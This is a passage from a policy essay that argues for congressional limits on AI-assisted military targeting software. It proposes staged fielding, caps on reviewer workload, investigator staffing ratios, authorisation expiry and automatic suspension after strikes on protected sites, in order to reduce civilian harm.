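These are serious arguments, but Deptula's account weakens two of them. He blames the delays on policy, not on a lack of intelligence or technology, and software would not have changed the requirement for a senior general's approval. He also says he would not use the civilian-protection tools in a war with China, where he expects thousands of targets a day and fewer civilians near the main ones. If he is right, the tools would not be used in the war that supporters cite to justify moving quickly. But a Pentagon official told the magazine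 that civilians would face much greater danger at that pace.

Another officer's story shows the value of waiting. In 2010 Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan when gunmen in a town fired on an American convoy. He could lawfully have bombed their positions, but the gunfire was doing little damage and he feared for the people in nearby buildings, so he waited. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the positions.

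The argument from existing law is correct but incomplete. The law requires a commander to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not specify how many analysts or minutes that takes. Unless somebody turns the duty into staff and procedures, the pace of targeting will determine how much verification is done.

Competition with China is the hardest argument to answer, since American rules don't bind Beijing. But haste has military drawbacks too. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from US start-ups were error-prone in Ukraine and that basic jamming defeated them. Hitting the wrong building also wastes a scarce missile. These risks don't justify slowing every purchase. Software that plans aircraft maintenance can go into service quickly, but software that nominates people for attack needs more checks.

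### Fielding in stages

Because the Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's own rules, Congress has to put any remedy it wants to last in a statute. The least restrictive option is to let a force use a new system in one command and against one easily recognised kind of target, such as radar sites, and expand its use only when the results meet a standard set in advance. Project Agincourt's leaders already accept part of this idea. According to MeriTalk, they wrote in October that "Evidence will decide outcomes" and promised that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems grow. A legislature could add civilian harm to the evidence they must collect.

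A small first stage can miss rare mistakes. If investigators check 300 nominations and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 1%. Among 13,000 targets, a 1% error rate would mean 130 mistakes. The force would need about 3,000 error-free checks to bring that upper limit down to 0.1%. Results from radar sites are also a poor guide to results for flats, so each new kind of target needs its own count. When a war starts, commanders will want to skip the remaining stages. The law could allow this for a fixed period, provided the commander notifies Congress and the force checks a larger sample of nominations.

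### Limits on nominations per reviewer

A cap on nominations directly limits the pace of review. A limit of sixteen per reviewer in an eight-hour shift would allow an average of half an hour for each, and reviewers could spend less time on easy cases and more on hard ones. The cap would apply whether the nominations came from software or from people.

A force under pressure could satisfy the cap on paper by counting a base with 20 buildings as one nomination, or by adding untrained reviewers to the roster. Counting aim points and publishing the training standard would address these problems. An enemy that learned the cap might also try to overload the reviewers with decoys. To deal with this, the law should exempt immediate self-defence and require the force to report each use of the exemption afterwards.

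### Staff and budgets tied to deployment

Congress could make funding for new targeting software conditional on a matching number of testers and investigators. In the worked example, the force needs one assessor for roughly every four targets it strikes per day, assuming the assessors work every day. Requiring that ratio would have exposed the problem in Iran before the strikes began, because a command planning to strike 340 targets a day with one assessor would have had to find dozens more or explain why it didn't have them. This remedy deserves priority because the others depend on somebody finding out what went wrong.

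Hiring more investigators would be slow to take effect, because they need months of training and a strike campaign can grow twentyfold in a day. The Pentagon struggled to fill its civilian-harm posts even before the recent cuts. A reserve of trained investigators, called up when strikes pass a set level, would help. Congress would also have to protect the funding from transfer to other uses. A fully staffed office can still do poor work, so an inspector should reopen a random sample of its closed cases.

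### Expiry dates

If an authorisation expires after, say, two years, a system's supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas critics would normally need one to stop it. By then the legislature also has evidence that it lacked at the start, so expiry partly addresses the Collingridge dilemma.

Legislatures often renew such powers with little change. Section 702, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, was enacted in 2008 with an expiry date, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The expiry dates did force a debate, because the 2024 renewal was hard fought and lasted only two years. Military software is harder to let lapse, particularly in wartime, so a deadline that would shut down Maven overnight is not a credible threat. Freezing the system when its authorisation expires would be more realistic. The force could keep the approved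 version for existing uses but could not add users, data sources or kinds of target until the legislature voted. The freeze would have to allow urgent security patches and fixes for faults that endanger civilians.

### Automatic suspension

Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, before investigators had finished their work. A targeting law could follow this precedent by suspending the relevant part of a system after a defined event, such as a strike on a school, a hospital or anything on the no-strike list, even before the cause is known.

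The definition has to rest on facts that emerge quickly. If suspension required an official finding of fault, nothing would have been suspended even nine months after the strike on the school in Minab. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit a school. A rule based on that fact could have halted attacks on other sites with equally old database entries until someone had checked them against a recent image, while letting the rest of the campaign continue.

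Automatic suspension gives units a reason to hide incidents, a risk that reports from outside the force would reduce. It also gives an enemy a reason to invent incidents, though a quick check of location and strike time would reduce that risk. Airlines could fly other planes while the 737 MAX was grounded, but a unit under fire may have no substitute for its software. A commander should therefore be able to lift a suspension for 72 hours by signing a written reason, which would go to the overseer the same day.
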